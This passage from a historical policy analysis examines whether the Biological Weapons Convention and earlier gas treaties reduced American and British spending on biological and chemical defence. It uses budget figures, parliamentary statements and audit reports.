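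The White House also continued to follow the subject. Early in 1971 Irwin (1971), in *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program*, told the president that a committee of senior officials would keep monitoring all of this research and would report again that November. Kissinger (1971), in *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs*, sent Nixon a memorandum on the review in March. A yearly review does not guarantee a budget, but it suggests that the government did not regard the problem as solved. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the 1969 decision in his memoirs, so the memoirs do not help explain their motives.

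Some of the saving was deliberate. NSSM 59 listed a "more economical program" among the advantages of restricting research to defence. The disadvantages it listed included a loss of expertise and a greater risk of technological surprise.

### Whether protection became worse

In the position paper they gave the House committee in 1969, Pentagon officials warned that giving up chemical and biological weapons unilaterally would eventually "seriously degrade" the country's ability to defend itself. They were defending a weapons programme under public attack, so their forecast needs checking against what followed.

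American biological defence was weak before the ban. In 1969 the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that the United States had no biological detector in service or in prospect, and no effective preventive treatment for a large attack or one with several agents. The group knew of no country that had solved these problems. More than two decades of work alongside a weapons programme had not produced a usable warning system. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already blamed technical difficulties for ineffective defences.

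By 1977 the Army had a detection and warning system under development, with final acceptance tests planned for 1980 and production for 1981. Work on detecting a cloud of microbes from a distance had not gone beyond theory. The Army was also testing new masks and planning four years of work on decontamination. The planned production date counts against the idea that the ban stopped such work, though it doesn't prove that the detector worked.

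Most of the remaining money went to medical research. The Surgeon General's programmes, which included vaccines, diagnosis and treatment, received about 65 per cent of the $14.1 million for fiscal 1977. The Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick had about 461 staff. The group at Edgewood responsible for detectors, masks and decontamination had about 40, and seven analysts at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah assessed how vulnerable the country was to biological attack. There are no matching figures for defensive staff in 1969, so these numbers show how the later programme divided its staff, but not the size of any cut.

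The analysts' methods had changed too. In 1966 the Army released harmless bacteria in the New York subway to find out how many passengers a covert attack might infect. By 1977 it normally assessed vulnerability through desk studies and simulated attacks only when the analysts needed more basic data. The Army may have made this change to avoid appearing to prepare an attack, but it also had another strong reason, because the public had learned about its earlier tests over American cities and was angry about them.

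The Army's historians describe that atmosphere in their preface, writing that the disgrace attached to biological warfare was intense and that "any association with the program is anathema." This is direct testimony that stigma had reached people who worked on defence, though it comes from an institution explaining itself to Congress. The historians do not name a project that lost money or a scientist who refused a job because of the stigma.

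The stigma was also much older than the ban. When Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, proposed the original programme to President Roosevelt in 1942, he called biological warfare "dirty business" and suggested putting a civilian agency in charge, partly to avoid alarming the public. But leaders feared an attack, and the stigma did not stop them from spending on the programme, which grew to 3,900 people during the war.

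Stigma more clearly delayed research in one case, which also predates the ban. Donald MacArthur, a senior Pentagon research official, told the House Committee on Appropriations in June 1969 that within five to ten years biologists might be able to create a new infectious organism to which people had no natural immunity. His department had considered a five-year, $10 million programme to find out whether this was possible. It had postponed the programme for two years because of falling funds, "growing criticism", and its reluctance to involve the National Academy of Sciences in something so controversial. Officials argued that they could do little to design defences without this knowledge. Many people opposed the research because it might equally have shown how to make the weapon.

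Defenders also need to know what an enemy is doing, and American officials knew very little. In October 1969 the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group called useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiling of biological weapons "nonexistent", although it had a Czech defector's report that the Warsaw Pact planned to use such weapons against an invasion. The ban cannot have caused this ignorance, which preceded it. A year later the group described the gap in nearly the same terms and argued that the American renunciation made it particularly important to give such intelligence higher priority. This recommendation, at least, was the opposite of the complacency that a ban might encourage.

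The intelligence agencies' budgets for the period remain largely secret, so it is unclear whether the agencies acted on it. The seven analysts at Dugway read intelligence reports but did not collect intelligence. Meanwhile the Soviet Union signed the BWC but secretly enlarged its weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992. American defensive spending, adjusted for inflation, therefore reached its lowest point while the main threat was growing. In hindsight the budget was probably too small, but officials had failed to see the Soviet programme before the treaty and might well have made the same mistake without a treaty.

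### The increases of the 1980s and after 2001

The decline reversed while the treaty stayed in force. Funding for biological defence was $14.9 million at the start of the Reagan administration and was expected to reach $73.2 million in 1987, almost a fourfold increase after inflation. The general build-up of those years raised overall defence spending by only about a third, so it explains only part of this increase.

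Fear of Soviet cheating is the most likely additional cause. An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 led American officials to suspect an accident at a weapons plant, and in 1981 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of supplying toxin weapons for use in South-East Asia. Advances in genetics added to the worry, as the Army's historians had already written in 1977 that genetic engineering might make biological weapons controllable enough to be militarily attractive. The ban may have helped to raise spending, because secretly keeping weapons in breach of a treaty makes a state look more dangerous than keeping them openly, though the suspected weapons would have alarmed American officials even without a ban.

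Higher spending did not always improve protection. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, found that some of the research concerned agents that were not validated threats, meaning that the government had not confirmed them as weapons an enemy was likely to have. This criticism is fair if the work displaced research on known dangers, but less convincing where intelligence is poor. In 1970, a programme confined to validated threats would have covered few Soviet weapons and left out the unconfirmed ones that were the reason for concern. Some research on unconfirmed agents was a sensible precaution, though that does not justify every project the auditors questioned.

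The largest increase followed the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn. Federal agencies spent more than $40 billion on biological defence between 2001 and 2007, or nearly $6 billion a year. This total is not directly comparable with the Army's figures because it includes civilian research, public health preparations and medicine stockpiles, which the Army's budget never covered. Congress also tightened the laboratory rules on dangerous pathogens, so research may not have grown at the same rate as spending. The BWC had by then been in force for more than 25 years, and it did not stop legislators from funding defence once they believed an attack was likely.

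## British biological defence: a cut that ministers linked to the treaty

British ministers explained the cut in biological defence to Parliament and twice cited the BWC, though they also gave other reasons. Their answers are unusually direct evidence that a ban reduced defensive effort. The ministers kept total spending secret, whereas American officials left detailed budgets but few explanations of why their own biological defence shrank.

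### The laboratory before the treaty

The Microbiological Research Establishment (MRE) was at Porton Down, a military research site near Salisbury in southern England. It grew out of a small group of scientists who began studying biological warfare in 1940. According to Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament, the MRE's early work showed that some disease-causing microbes could survive for a long time in British night air, and that an attacker could cover large areas of the country with bacteria within hours.

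Britain had also once worked on biological weapons. The government closed its chemical and biological weapons programme in the 1950s, according to *The Truth About Porton Down*, a page by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which now works at the site. The change was probably more gradual than that suggests. A review of Brian Balmer's *Britain and Biological Warfare*, a history of 1930 to 1965 that draws on government committee papers, describes repeated delays, funding shortfalls and periods without a policy as the programme drifted from weapons towards defence.

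Britain had no offensive programme to close when the BWC opened for signature in 1972, so the treaty could not have deprived its defensive researchers of laboratories and staff they shared with weapons developers, as may have happened at Fort Detrick. The main remaining explanations for the later cut are a lower estimate of the threat and a shortage of money.

Before 1972, the government had apparently considered handing the laboratory over to civilians. Robert Brown, the junior defence minister responsible for the Army, told MPs that a review had been going on for a decade and that the government had decided in 1971 to keep the MRE under military control (Hansard, 1976). By 1976 civilian customers were paying for about a third of the laboratory's work. But the prospect of a treaty could already have influenced the discussion in 1971, because Britain had proposed in 1968 that diplomats deal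 with biological weapons separately from chemical ones (Robinson, 2008, *Bringing the CBW Conventions Closer Together*).

### The review and the closure

In March 1976 the government announced in its annual defence White Paper that it would review research on chemical and biological defence to make "significant economies". Michael Hamilton, the Conservative MP whose constituency included Porton Down, objected that the site was a modest insurance policy against a growing danger. Brown replied on 1 April that the government was not claiming the threat had receded. He said the level of provision in the 1950s and 1960s was no longer appropriate given other demands on scarce resources, and that Porton Down had to adjust because of "the current need for economy". He said some research should continue because not every country had joined the BWC and the treaty had no provision for verification.

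In November John Gilbert, another defence minister, announced the conclusion that about 10 scientists and their supporting staff, working within the nearby Chemical Defence Establishment, would be enough to meet future military needs in biological defence (Hansard, 1976). He did not mention the treaty.

A year later Winston Churchill, a Conservative MP and grandson of the wartime prime minister, asked what evidence of a reduced threat had justified the cut. Gilbert replied that the government had assessed the threat "in the light of ratification of the Biological Weapons Convention" and had considered competing demands for resources (Hansard, 1977). He cited no evidence about Soviet activities. He added that the Home Secretary was responsible for protecting civilians, so the review may have made a sensible decision for the armed forces without settling what civilians needed.

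The government took longer to decide what to do with the rest of the laboratory. In February 1978 it announced that it would keep the MRE for civilian work at about two-thirds of its existing strength, according to Hansard (1978). On 1 April 1979 the Public Health Laboratory Service took over the laboratory, which became the Centre for Applied Microbiology and Research.

A Conservative government took office in May, and Churchill asked the new Defence Secretary, Francis Pym, to reconsider the closure. Pym answered in July that it had followed "an assessment of requirements in the light of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention", according to Hansard (1979). He said a small team was continuing the defensive research, and he did not mention money.

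### The size of the cut

The MRE had nearly 400 staff when the review began. Patrick Jenkin, then the Conservative spokesman on social services, told the Commons in February 1979 that perhaps 25 of them would transfer to the Chemical Defence Establishment. About a third of the laboratory's work was already civilian. If staff divided their time in the same proportions, the equivalent of roughly 260 people had been working on defence, and the cut removed about 90 per cent of that effort.

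Spending is harder to trace. In November 1978, Lord Wells-Pestell, speaking for the government, said the Ministry of Defence spent about £1.6 million a year on the MRE (Hansard, 1978). The ministry had been deliberately running down the laboratory, so it had probably spent more before the review. Wells-Pestell expected the civilian centre to cost £2 million to £2.5 million a year, partly because the buildings needed alterations. Government spending on the laboratory was therefore due to rise as its defence work ended. The centre would still make anthrax vaccine and diagnose dangerous infections, both useful in a biological attack, so the size of the loss to defence depends partly on whether that work counts as defence.

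Ministers released a short series of figures for the Ministry of Defence's biological research contracts with universities and polytechnics. The table's middle column shows the amounts from Hansard, and the last column adjusts them approximately for inflation using British retail prices.

| Financial year | Contracts | In 1974–75 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | £42,601 | £43,000 |
| 1975–76 | £49,938 | £40,000 |
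| 1976–77 | £38,413 | £27,000 |
| 1977–78 | £36,703 | £22,000 |
| 1978–79 (estimated) | £3,510 | £2,000 |

The contracts kept most of their value in the first full year after the treaty entered into force, then lost about a third of it in the year of the review. Gilbert attributed the collapse in 1978–79 to the forthcoming closure of the MRE. The final figure therefore resulted from the decision to close the laboratory and is not separate evidence that the treaty caused that decision. The research was also fairly general. It included work on the structure of biological membranes and how the herpes virus infects cells, and none of it used microbes that the government classed as dangerous.

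### How much the ministers' reasons prove

As a minister, Gilbert gave a reason for the cut that the government was willing to defend in public, which a budget figure alone would not provide. He linked ratification of the treaty to the assessment of the threat, and that assessment to the cut, which is how a lulling effect would work. The Soviet Union was secretly enlarging its weapons programme at the time, so any reassurance that British officials took from the treaty was misplaced.

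Graham Pearson, who ran the defence establishment at Porton Down from 1984 to 1995, later gave a similar account. In *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions* (2004), he writes that the treaty's entry into force led to "a feeling" in Britain and the United States that they could significantly reduce the resources for biological defence. His account supports the ministers' explanation but doesn't independently prove it, because he took charge after the decision and doesn't say who had this feeling.

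The order in which ministers gave their reasons weakens the case that the treaty was the main cause of the cut. Brown first justified the review by the need to save money, and ministers cited the treaty as a reason for the cut only after Churchill had demanded evidence about the threat. By then the government had negotiated an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund and agreed to reduce public spending. A minister might well prefer to credit a treaty that Britain had initiated rather than admit to saving money on protection against disease. The government was also reducing chemical defence research, although no treaty yet banned chemical weapons.

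Pym's answer is probably not independent confirmation of Gilbert's, although Pym belonged to the other party and had not made the decision. Both men described an assessment "in the light of" the convention, and civil servants in the same department probably drafted both replies.

Ministers were not always reliable on this subject either. Brown told the Commons in 1976 that Britain had "never possessed" biological weapons. In 1990 another defence minister said that Britain had stopped possessing and producing chemical and biological weapons in the late 1950s (Hansard, 1990). The two statements are hard to reconcile, though the difference may be because he was speaking of both kinds of weapon together.

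On the day he cited the treaty, Gilbert refused to disclose what Britain was spending on protection against chemical and biological attack, or what it had spent in 1970–71 and 1973–74. Those figures might have shown whether funding was already falling before the treaty entered into force.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The government began a review in 1976 because it needed savings, and the treaty helps to explain why the review cut biological defence so heavily. Officials would have found it easier to cut protection against a weapon that the Soviet Union had just promised to give up. The threat assessment itself would be better evidence than ministers' short descriptions of it.

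### A slow recovery at Porton Down

The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk happened in April 1979, the month the MRE passed to civilian control. By March 1980 Western newspapers were reporting the outbreak widely, and at the end of that month the Ministry of Defence took back a secure laboratory at Porton Down. *Chemical Warfare* (1980), an article in the State Research Bulletin, a magazine critical of British security policy, describes the laboratory's purpose as new biological warfare research. The ministry told the magazine that it had foreseen the laboratory's return at the time of the original transfer and that its policy had not changed.

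The parliamentary record supports the ministry's account of the timing. In February 1980 Jenkin, by then Social Services Secretary, said that a production unit, apparently the same facility, was on loan from the Ministry of Defence under an agreement that envisaged its return on 31 March (Hansard, 1980). The return is therefore weak evidence that news of Sverdlovsk led the government to reverse its cut.

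At the time of the 1979 transfer, the ministry put the remaining defence scientists in a new Defence Microbiology Division within the Chemical Defence Establishment. Pearson writes that about 12 scientists were meant to keep watch on biological weapons but spent most of their time working out how to decontaminate Gruinard, a Scottish island where Britain had tested anthrax during the Second World War. They finished in 1986. The passages he reproduces from the government's annual defence statements for 1980 to 1986 are almost entirely about chemical weapons, though the 1982 statement mentions Sverdlovsk.

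There is no public sign that Britain matched the American increase of the 1980s, although it belonged to the same treaty and knew about the same outbreak. A minister was still refusing to disclose the British team's budget in 1988, so the team may have grown in secret (Hansard, 1988).

More visible investment came later. A Dstl timeline dates the opening of a Pathogen Handling Laboratory at Porton Down to 1999, two decades after the MRE closed as a defence centre. On 15 March 2018 the Defence Secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced £48 million for a new Chemical Weapons Defence Centre there, according to Public Finance's *Funding boost for Porton Down chemical defence centre* (2018). The announcement came eleven days after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia were poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury.

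That money was for chemical analysis, so it did not restore what biological defence had lost. Construction was due to start the following month, which suggests that officials had planned the centre before the poisoning. Williamson announced one biological measure in the same speech, an offer of anthrax vaccine to troops at the highest readiness.

### What Britain lost in the meantime

In 1979 Hamilton warned that the government might have to re-create the MRE "almost at once and at vast expense". That did not happen, partly because much of the MRE continued under civilian control. The government planned to keep 220 staff, and the centre retained its most secure laboratory for work on dangerous microbes.

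Experienced people were harder to keep. Jenkin told the Commons that the long uncertainty had led many staff to resign, including some of the ablest. David Ennals, the minister taking over the laboratory, said after a visit that morale was improving. Each had a political reason for his view, but neither disputed that the staff had faced a long period of doubt. Hamilton worried that the closure would break up teams that had worked together for years. Even the scientists who stayed in defence had little time for new threats while working on Gruinard.

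Britain's ability to respond to a biological attack also came to depend on public health decisions. In early 1980 ministers expected to have stocks of anthrax vaccine, which could be stored for about two years, when the production unit returned to the Ministry of Defence. Jenkin considered the stocks ample for controlling disease but did not say whether they would be enough to vaccinate an army. The health department kept the centre's running costs at around £3.6 million a year in 1982–83 prices (Hansard, 1982). Two years later the centre's managers were considering closing some of its research and reference facilities (Hansard, 1984). The site's future was still unsettled in May 2025, when the local MP, John Glen, raised it again in the Commons, having first done so in 2010 (Hansard, *UK Health Security Agency*, 2025).

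No enemy attacked Britain with biological weapons during these years, so we cannot know how much protection the country lost through the cut. A larger team would probably not have uncovered the Soviet programme, which was a task for the intelligence agencies. But some of its members could have worked on detectors and treatments in the early 1980s while others cleaned up Gruinard.

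## Chemical defence, which shrank before there was a ban

Chemical weapons offer a way to check how much of the fall in biological defence the BWC caused. No worldwide treaty banned possession of chemical weapons until 1997, and the United States did not even ratify the Geneva Protocol, which banned their use, until 1975. Yet American chemical defence shrank after the First World War and again after Vietnam, and Britain cut its own chemical defence research in the late 1970s. None of these declines required a treaty against possession.

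### The Chemical Warfare Service between the wars

The US Army created the Chemical Warfare Service in June 1918 to handle all gas work, from filling shells to designing masks. By the end of the war it had about 22,000 officers and men. The Secretary of War, Newton Baker, and the Army's chief of staff, Peyton March, then recommended that Congress abolish the Service and that governments outlaw gas by treaty. According to the Army Chemical Review, the branch's professional magazine, older officers found chemical warfare undignified, and many thought the engineers could do the peacetime work. Congress instead made the Service permanent in 1920.

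Governments agreed on the first post-war treaty against gas at Washington in February 1922. It prohibited the use of gas in war, but France did not ratify it and it never took effect. It still changed American policy, as the War Department ordered the Service to stop filling shells and containers with gas, except for the few it needed to perfect defensive equipment. The British Prime Minister told MPs that July that Congress had allowed research to continue (Hansard, 1922).

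The Service's funding fell to its lowest point, $600,000, in 1923, when the Service had only 64 of the 100 regular officers it was allowed. The timing suggests that the treaty did some damage, but the whole Army was short of money in those years. The Service had its fewest enlisted men, 261, in 1919, three years before the treaty. Its funding was already past its lowest point when diplomats agreed the Geneva Protocol.

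The treaty and the Army's own policies restricted offensive work more than defence. The Service concentrated on protection in the 1920s and adopted a new mask in five sizes. Until 1930 the General Staff allowed the rest of the Army to train only in defence against gas. In 1932 diplomats were discussing a wider ban that would have covered research, production and training. General Douglas MacArthur objected to any agreement that would stop peacetime preparation, including work on defensive equipment.

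The prospect of a ban also gave the Service a reason to campaign. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online exhibit, describes how its chief, Amos Fries, lobbied against the Geneva Protocol with the chemical industry, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups. Most of them had careers or sales to protect, but the veterans did not, and some had been through gas attacks. The Senate declined to ratify the protocol. In 1925 the Service's magazine, the Chemical Warfare Bulletin, printed Brigadier General C. L'H. Ruggles's warning to the Service's graduating officers that earlier agreements had failed and that every nation had to prepare in peacetime to use gas effectively.

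*Chemical Warfare*, an April 1936 article in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, made the same argument about the years before the First World War. It claimed that propaganda against gas had convinced even wise men that nobody would use it, discouraged experiments, and achieved "only a delay in the development of a defense." The American experience fits this claim poorly. Al Mauroni, a US Air Force specialist on unconventional weapons, writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the War Department was "curiously uninterested" in gas even after two years of gas warfare in Europe. American troops went to France dependent on British and French masks. By 1917 nobody could have believed that armies would refrain from using gas, so faith in a prohibition cannot explain the lack of masks.

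Fries's better argument for keeping offensive research was that mask designers needed to know which gases chemists were developing, and that a country that stopped studying gases could not prepare its defences. But offensive research did not prevent the worst surprise of the period. In 1935 a captain at the Chemical Warfare School wrote that no known gas was superior to those of the First World War. In 1936 a German chemist discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. The Americans learned of the German work only around the end of the Second World War, although they had been free to study new gases throughout.

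In 1937 Congress passed a bill to rename the Service the Chemical Corps, which would have raised its standing within the Army. President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed the bill. In his *Letter to the Senate on Chemicals in Warfare* (1937), he wrote that he hoped the Service could one day be "entirely abolished" and that he wanted to do nothing to make any bureau studying gas permanent. He also accepted that the country's defensive needs required the study of gas.

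The president's public disapproval affected the Service's name but apparently did not reduce its work. According to the Army Chemical Review, the Service's missions grew, partly because aircraft had made chemical attack more dangerous and created a need for new defences. In the year of the veto, its main arsenal reopened a mustard gas plant and made 154 tons of the gas.

Britain took part in the same agreements and increased its protective effort. The government planned to spend £169,700 on gas research in 1922–23, the year after it signed the Washington treaty. The MP who asked about this spending put the figure for two years earlier at £53,870. Prices had fallen since, so the real increase was more than threefold. The Prime Minister said the money was for research on protection, and that Britain had made no gas since the armistice except the small quantities this research required.

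Britain ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1930. By the outbreak of war in 1939, the government had issued gas masks to tens of millions of civilians. The United States, which had not ratified the Protocol, made no comparable effort before the war. The most likely reason for the difference is that German bombers could reach London but not New York. British ministers also had little reason to relax under the Protocol, because it allowed every country to keep gas and the aircraft to drop it.

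### The attempt to abolish the Chemical Corps

The Service finally became the Chemical Corps in 1946. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, he took a milder position on chemical ones. He reaffirmed that the United States would not use lethal chemical weapons first and extended the promise to incapacitating ones. The country kept its stockpile for retaliation, but the Army stopped making new chemical weapons that year.

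On 11 January 1973 the Army announced that its chief of staff, General Creighton Abrams, had recommended abolishing the Chemical Corps. The Ordnance Corps was to absorb what remained. The Army closed the Chemical School in Alabama and merged it with the Ordnance School in Maryland.

The end of the Vietnam War is the simplest explanation, though a general cut to the Army does not explain why Abrams chose to eliminate this branch altogether. The Army Chemical Review notes that the Army was about to lose a third of its strength, and Mauroni writes that Abrams was looking for ways to reduce what the Army had built up for the war.

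The Corps also had a very bad reputation by then. The use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam had caused international protest. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the Army tested nerve agents in the open air. The Army was dumping old chemical weapons at sea, and in July 1969 it disclosed that a sarin leak on the Japanese island of Okinawa had exposed 24 Americans. Congress responded in November with controls on testing and transport. The sheep deaths did political damage even though it was still in dispute years later whether nerve agent had caused them. The Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War* (1983) calls the evidence "shaky".

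Mauroni blames these events and Nixon's announcement for the halt in modernising chemical weapons, but he mentions only the reduction in infrastructure when he explains Abrams's decision. Stigma may still have made the Corps an easier target, since few politicians would have defended it enthusiastically. But the Army had never valued the branch highly, even before the protests of the late 1960s. In 1960 the colonel in charge of its training command complained that much of the Army saw chemical training as an annoying distraction, and that units had trained without purpose for 40 years.

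Funding also fell. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that wanted the United States to build new chemical weapons, reports that money for chemical warfare programmes fell from $145.5 million in 1972 to $111 million in 1978. After inflation, that is a cut of about half. These totals cover weapons as well as defence. Two senior Pentagon officials later acknowledged that for most of the decade the United States had done little to improve chemical protection and had neglected training.

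By 1975 the Corps had 2,250 soldiers, against an estimated 80,000 chemical specialists in the Soviet armed forces. The Corps also lost much of its museum collection, which the Chemical School had used for teaching. When the museum closed, the Army packed the collection into crates and left some of them outdoors without cover for up to two years. Curators who opened the crates in 1984 found about 8,000 of the more than 10,000 objects, and over half of those had decayed beyond repair. The records of where the objects came from had disappeared. The episode suggests that the Army took little care of the branch's knowledge, although the objects themselves had no direct defensive use.

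Two things saved the Corps. Congress had established it by law, so the Army could not abolish it alone. And in October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel with Soviet-made equipment. The Israelis captured some of it, including portable shelters against chemical attack and gear for decontaminating aircraft and tanks. Soviet armoured vehicles also had systems to protect their crews from contaminated air. This suggested to American officers that the Soviet army expected to fight on contaminated ground.

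The Army re-established the Corps in 1976 and the Chemical School in December 1979, but funding came later. In 1977 Congress directed the Army to improve collective protection, meaning filtered air for a whole crew or shelter. According to the Heritage Foundation, Congress provided no additional funds for this, and the chemical budget was still falling in 1978.

This recovery did not require a change to any treaty. Officials needed physical evidence of what the Soviet Union was preparing for, and they found it in a tank with air filters. The secret Soviet biological programme left no similar evidence on a battlefield. That difference alone could have slowed the recovery of biological defence, even without the BWC.

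Britain cut chemical defence research too. According to Hansard, John Gilbert, the minister who had linked the biological cut to the BWC, told MPs on 5 December 1978 that the government was reducing chemical research and concentrating it at Porton Down. An outstation at Nancekuke in Cornwall was closing. Gilbert did not mention a treaty, and the savings review of 1976 had covered both chemical and biological research.

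### Weapons money that went to defence

While the Corps was recovering, the Army asked Congress to pay for a new plant in Arkansas to make binary artillery shells, which hold two less poisonous chemicals that combine in flight to form a nerve agent. Congress refused $5.5 million for the plant in fiscal year 1975. The Army asked for $8.8 million the next year, and Congress refused again. The Heritage Foundation writes that the reason given was to allow another year for progress in arms control talks, and that the $8.8 million went to defensive equipment instead.

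The foundation was arguing for the plant, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate what its opponents did for defence. Its account does not establish that defence gained $8.8 million overall, because the Army could have cut its other requests for masks and detectors in response. The sum was also small, roughly 8 per cent of the whole chemical budget two years later. Still, legislators withheld money from a weapon because of a possible future ban, and the money apparently went to protection.

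In 1982, Senator Gary Hart similarly proposed spending $54 million on defensive equipment instead of the nerve-gas shells the Reagan administration wanted. The Senate narrowly defeated his amendment, but the House removed the money for the shells anyway, and the final bill left it out. Hart and his allies saw defence as a respectable alternative to the weapon, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who find a weapon repugnant will also refuse to fund protection against it.

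### More money, little readiness

Funding for all chemical programmes rose under President Reagan from $259 million in fiscal 1981 to $705 million in 1983, and his administration intended about 70 per cent of its programme for protection. Congress appropriated about $340 million for defence against chemical and biological weapons for 1982 and about $740 million for 1985. These totals add up the figures for each armed service in *Chemical Warfare*, a July 1986 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO).

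The House Committee on Foreign Affairs had asked GAO whether these defences were adequate. The auditors found that in many areas the Pentagon had never defined "adequate", so they measured progress since 1982 against the Pentagon's own expectations. Between September 1984 and August 1985 they studied documents and interviewed officials, from headquarters down to individual programmes. In Europe they chose sites from a study of units that the Warsaw Pact might attack with chemicals. This was a sensible way to find people who knew the subject, but it could not show what proportion of American units were ready.

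They found that the Army had rewritten all its non-medical doctrine on chemical defence and had substantially improved training. Medical doctrine was inadequate in every service, and the research meant to correct gaps in equipment had mostly failed. In its assessments, the Pentagon concluded that most forces could survive a first chemical attack, but it was much less certain how well troops could keep fighting in protective clothing.

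The auditors repeat a common explanation that spending rose because the United States had let its defensive programme "diminish dramatically" in the decade after it stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969. They did not test whether the halt caused the neglect. They do show that Congress, after discovering the neglect, repeatedly told the Pentagon to give defence a higher priority and approved most of the money it requested.

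The Gulf War of 1990–91 then put American troops opposite an army that had chemical weapons. GAO reported in May 1991 that soldiers had lacked equipment and training. Its longer study, *Chemical and Biological Defense* (1996), found that units often arrived without protective clothing or adequate detectors. Some had detector paper and decontamination kits up to two years past their expiry dates, and stocks of vaccine against biological agents were too small. Problems remained even though troops had about six months to train and find supplies before major combat began. Iraq did not use the weapons, but the auditors thought that an attack could have caused significant casualties.

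They named complacency and a lack of attention from commanders among the root causes. A ban on possession cannot have produced that complacency, since none existed. Mauroni attributes it to defence leaders' reliance on vague threats of retaliation and on the existence of a specialist corps to deal with the danger. But he also links part of the decline to disarmament, arguing that the Chemical Corps lost influence within the Army when the United States gave up modernising its chemical weapons at the end of the Cold War. Chemical defence had drawn some of its political influence from the weapons programme, as American biological defence had once depended on the biological weapons programme for laboratories.

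For the 1996 report, GAO used the Gulf War as a baseline and checked whether ground units that would deploy early in a new war met military readiness standards. None of the active divisions or early-deploying reserve units GAO visited had all their required equipment. Three active divisions lacked at least half of their protective suits. Only 10 per cent of the joint exercises that four major commands held in fiscal 1995 included any chemical or biological training. The Pentagon met five of its 11 research goals for January 1996 on time. An automatic chemical alarm, in development since 1978, was still unfinished.

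Much of the equipment problem would have been cheap to solve. The early-deploying divisions in the continental United States could have filled their gaps for about $15 million. The Army had budgeted money for chemical equipment and training, but commanders spent very little of it on equipment and used the rest of the operating funds for purposes such as running bases, improving soldiers' living conditions and deploying to Haiti and Somalia. The auditors could not trace the diverted money without going through individual vouchers. The budget therefore overstates what the Army spent on chemical defence.

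The Army's own studies had found similar weaknesses in 1986, 1987 and 1989, before the CWC opened for signature in 1993. Officers told the auditors they attributed their choices to smaller budgets, more frequent deployments and more urgent threats. The treaty might also have encouraged some officers to relax, though the United States had yet to ratify it in 1996.

### Banned and unbanned fields compared

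If the BWC reduced spending on biological defence, that spending should have fallen more than spending on chemical defence, since possessing chemical weapons was still legal. General pressures such as the end of the Vietnam War affected both, so subtracting the fall in chemical spending from the fall in biological spending should leave roughly the treaty's effect. The American figures allow a rough comparison.

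| | Biological defence | Chemical programmes, including weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty ban on possession | From 1975 | None until 1997 |
| Change in the 1970s, after inflation | −46% (1971–77) | −51% (1972–78) |
| Growth in the 1980s, current dollars | 4.9 times (1981–87) | 4.9 times (1981–86, as requested) |

Taken at face value, the comparison gives no reason to think the treaty reduced funding. Funding for the banned field shrank slightly less than funding for the unbanned one and grew back by the same factor. The close match in the last row is partly luck, because the end years differ and one figure is a budget request. The chemical totals may also include some biological work, but the biological budget was only about an eighth the size of the chemical one, so this overlap could not have made the two trends look alike.

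A more serious problem is that the chemical column includes spending on weapons. Suppose that defence made up half of the chemical budget in 1972 and 70 per cent in 1978. Chemical defence would then have lost only about 32 per cent of its purchasing power, noticeably less than biological defence lost. These shares are invented, but plausible for a country that had stopped making chemical weapons and was starting to worry about protection. The figures make a large treaty effect in the United States unlikely, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

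British experience suggests a larger role for the treaty. A single savings review cut the staff effort in biological defence by about 90 per cent but left the chemical establishment open. Something specific to biology explains the difference, and the treaty is the obvious candidate. Ministers may also have thought a chemical attack more likely, whatever the treaties permitted, because the Soviet army was openly equipped for one.

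The chemical field was also restricted. The United States had halted production by its own decision, and the BWC committed its members to negotiate a ban on chemical weapons. Congress gave those negotiations as a reason to refuse the Arkansas plant. If officials were already planning for a chemical ban, that planning could have lowered chemical spending years before the ban existed. The comparison would then underestimate the effect of bans, because both fields were partly under one.

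Stigma creates the same difficulty, because journalists and protesters in the late 1960s commonly treated chemical and biological weapons as a single subject. If stigma reduced both budgets equally, subtracting one from the other removes its effect along with the effect of Vietnam. The treaty then looks harmless, even though the stigma that helped produce it may have damaged defence in both fields.

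The military budget as a whole, which carried no comparable stigma, provides a crude comparison. It fell by about 5 per cent a year between 1968 and 1976. Chemical programmes lost about 11 per cent a year between 1972 and 1978, and biological defence lost about 10 per cent a year over nearly the same period. The post-war cuts therefore probably explain only part of either decline. Stigma could explain some of the rest, but so could the end of weapons production in both fields in 1969, which removed the work commanders had valued most.

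## Bans that came with money for defence

American spending on chemical and biological defence rose after a worldwide ban on possessing chemical weapons. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997), and one of the Senate's conditions required the Pentagon to strengthen its defences. The treaty may have stimulated the spending, but fear of terrorism, the lessons of the Gulf War and an earlier reform of the Pentagon's programme could each have raised it without a treaty.

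### The complacency warning

Three former Secretaries of Defense testified against the treaty on 8 April 1997. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of the hearings, contains several versions of the lulling argument. James Schlesinger said that the illusion of protection would tempt the country to reduce its defensive work, and he wanted formal safeguards to prevent this. Donald Rumsfeld agreed. A fourth former secretary, Richard Cheney, predicted in a letter that ratification would lead to complacency. All four also opposed the treaty on other grounds, chiefly that nobody could verify compliance.

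The third witness, Caspar Weinberger, spent most of his opening statement on verification, enforcement and intrusive inspections. He wanted the United States to keep improving its masks and protective clothing, but feared that Article X would require it to share the results with countries such as Iran.

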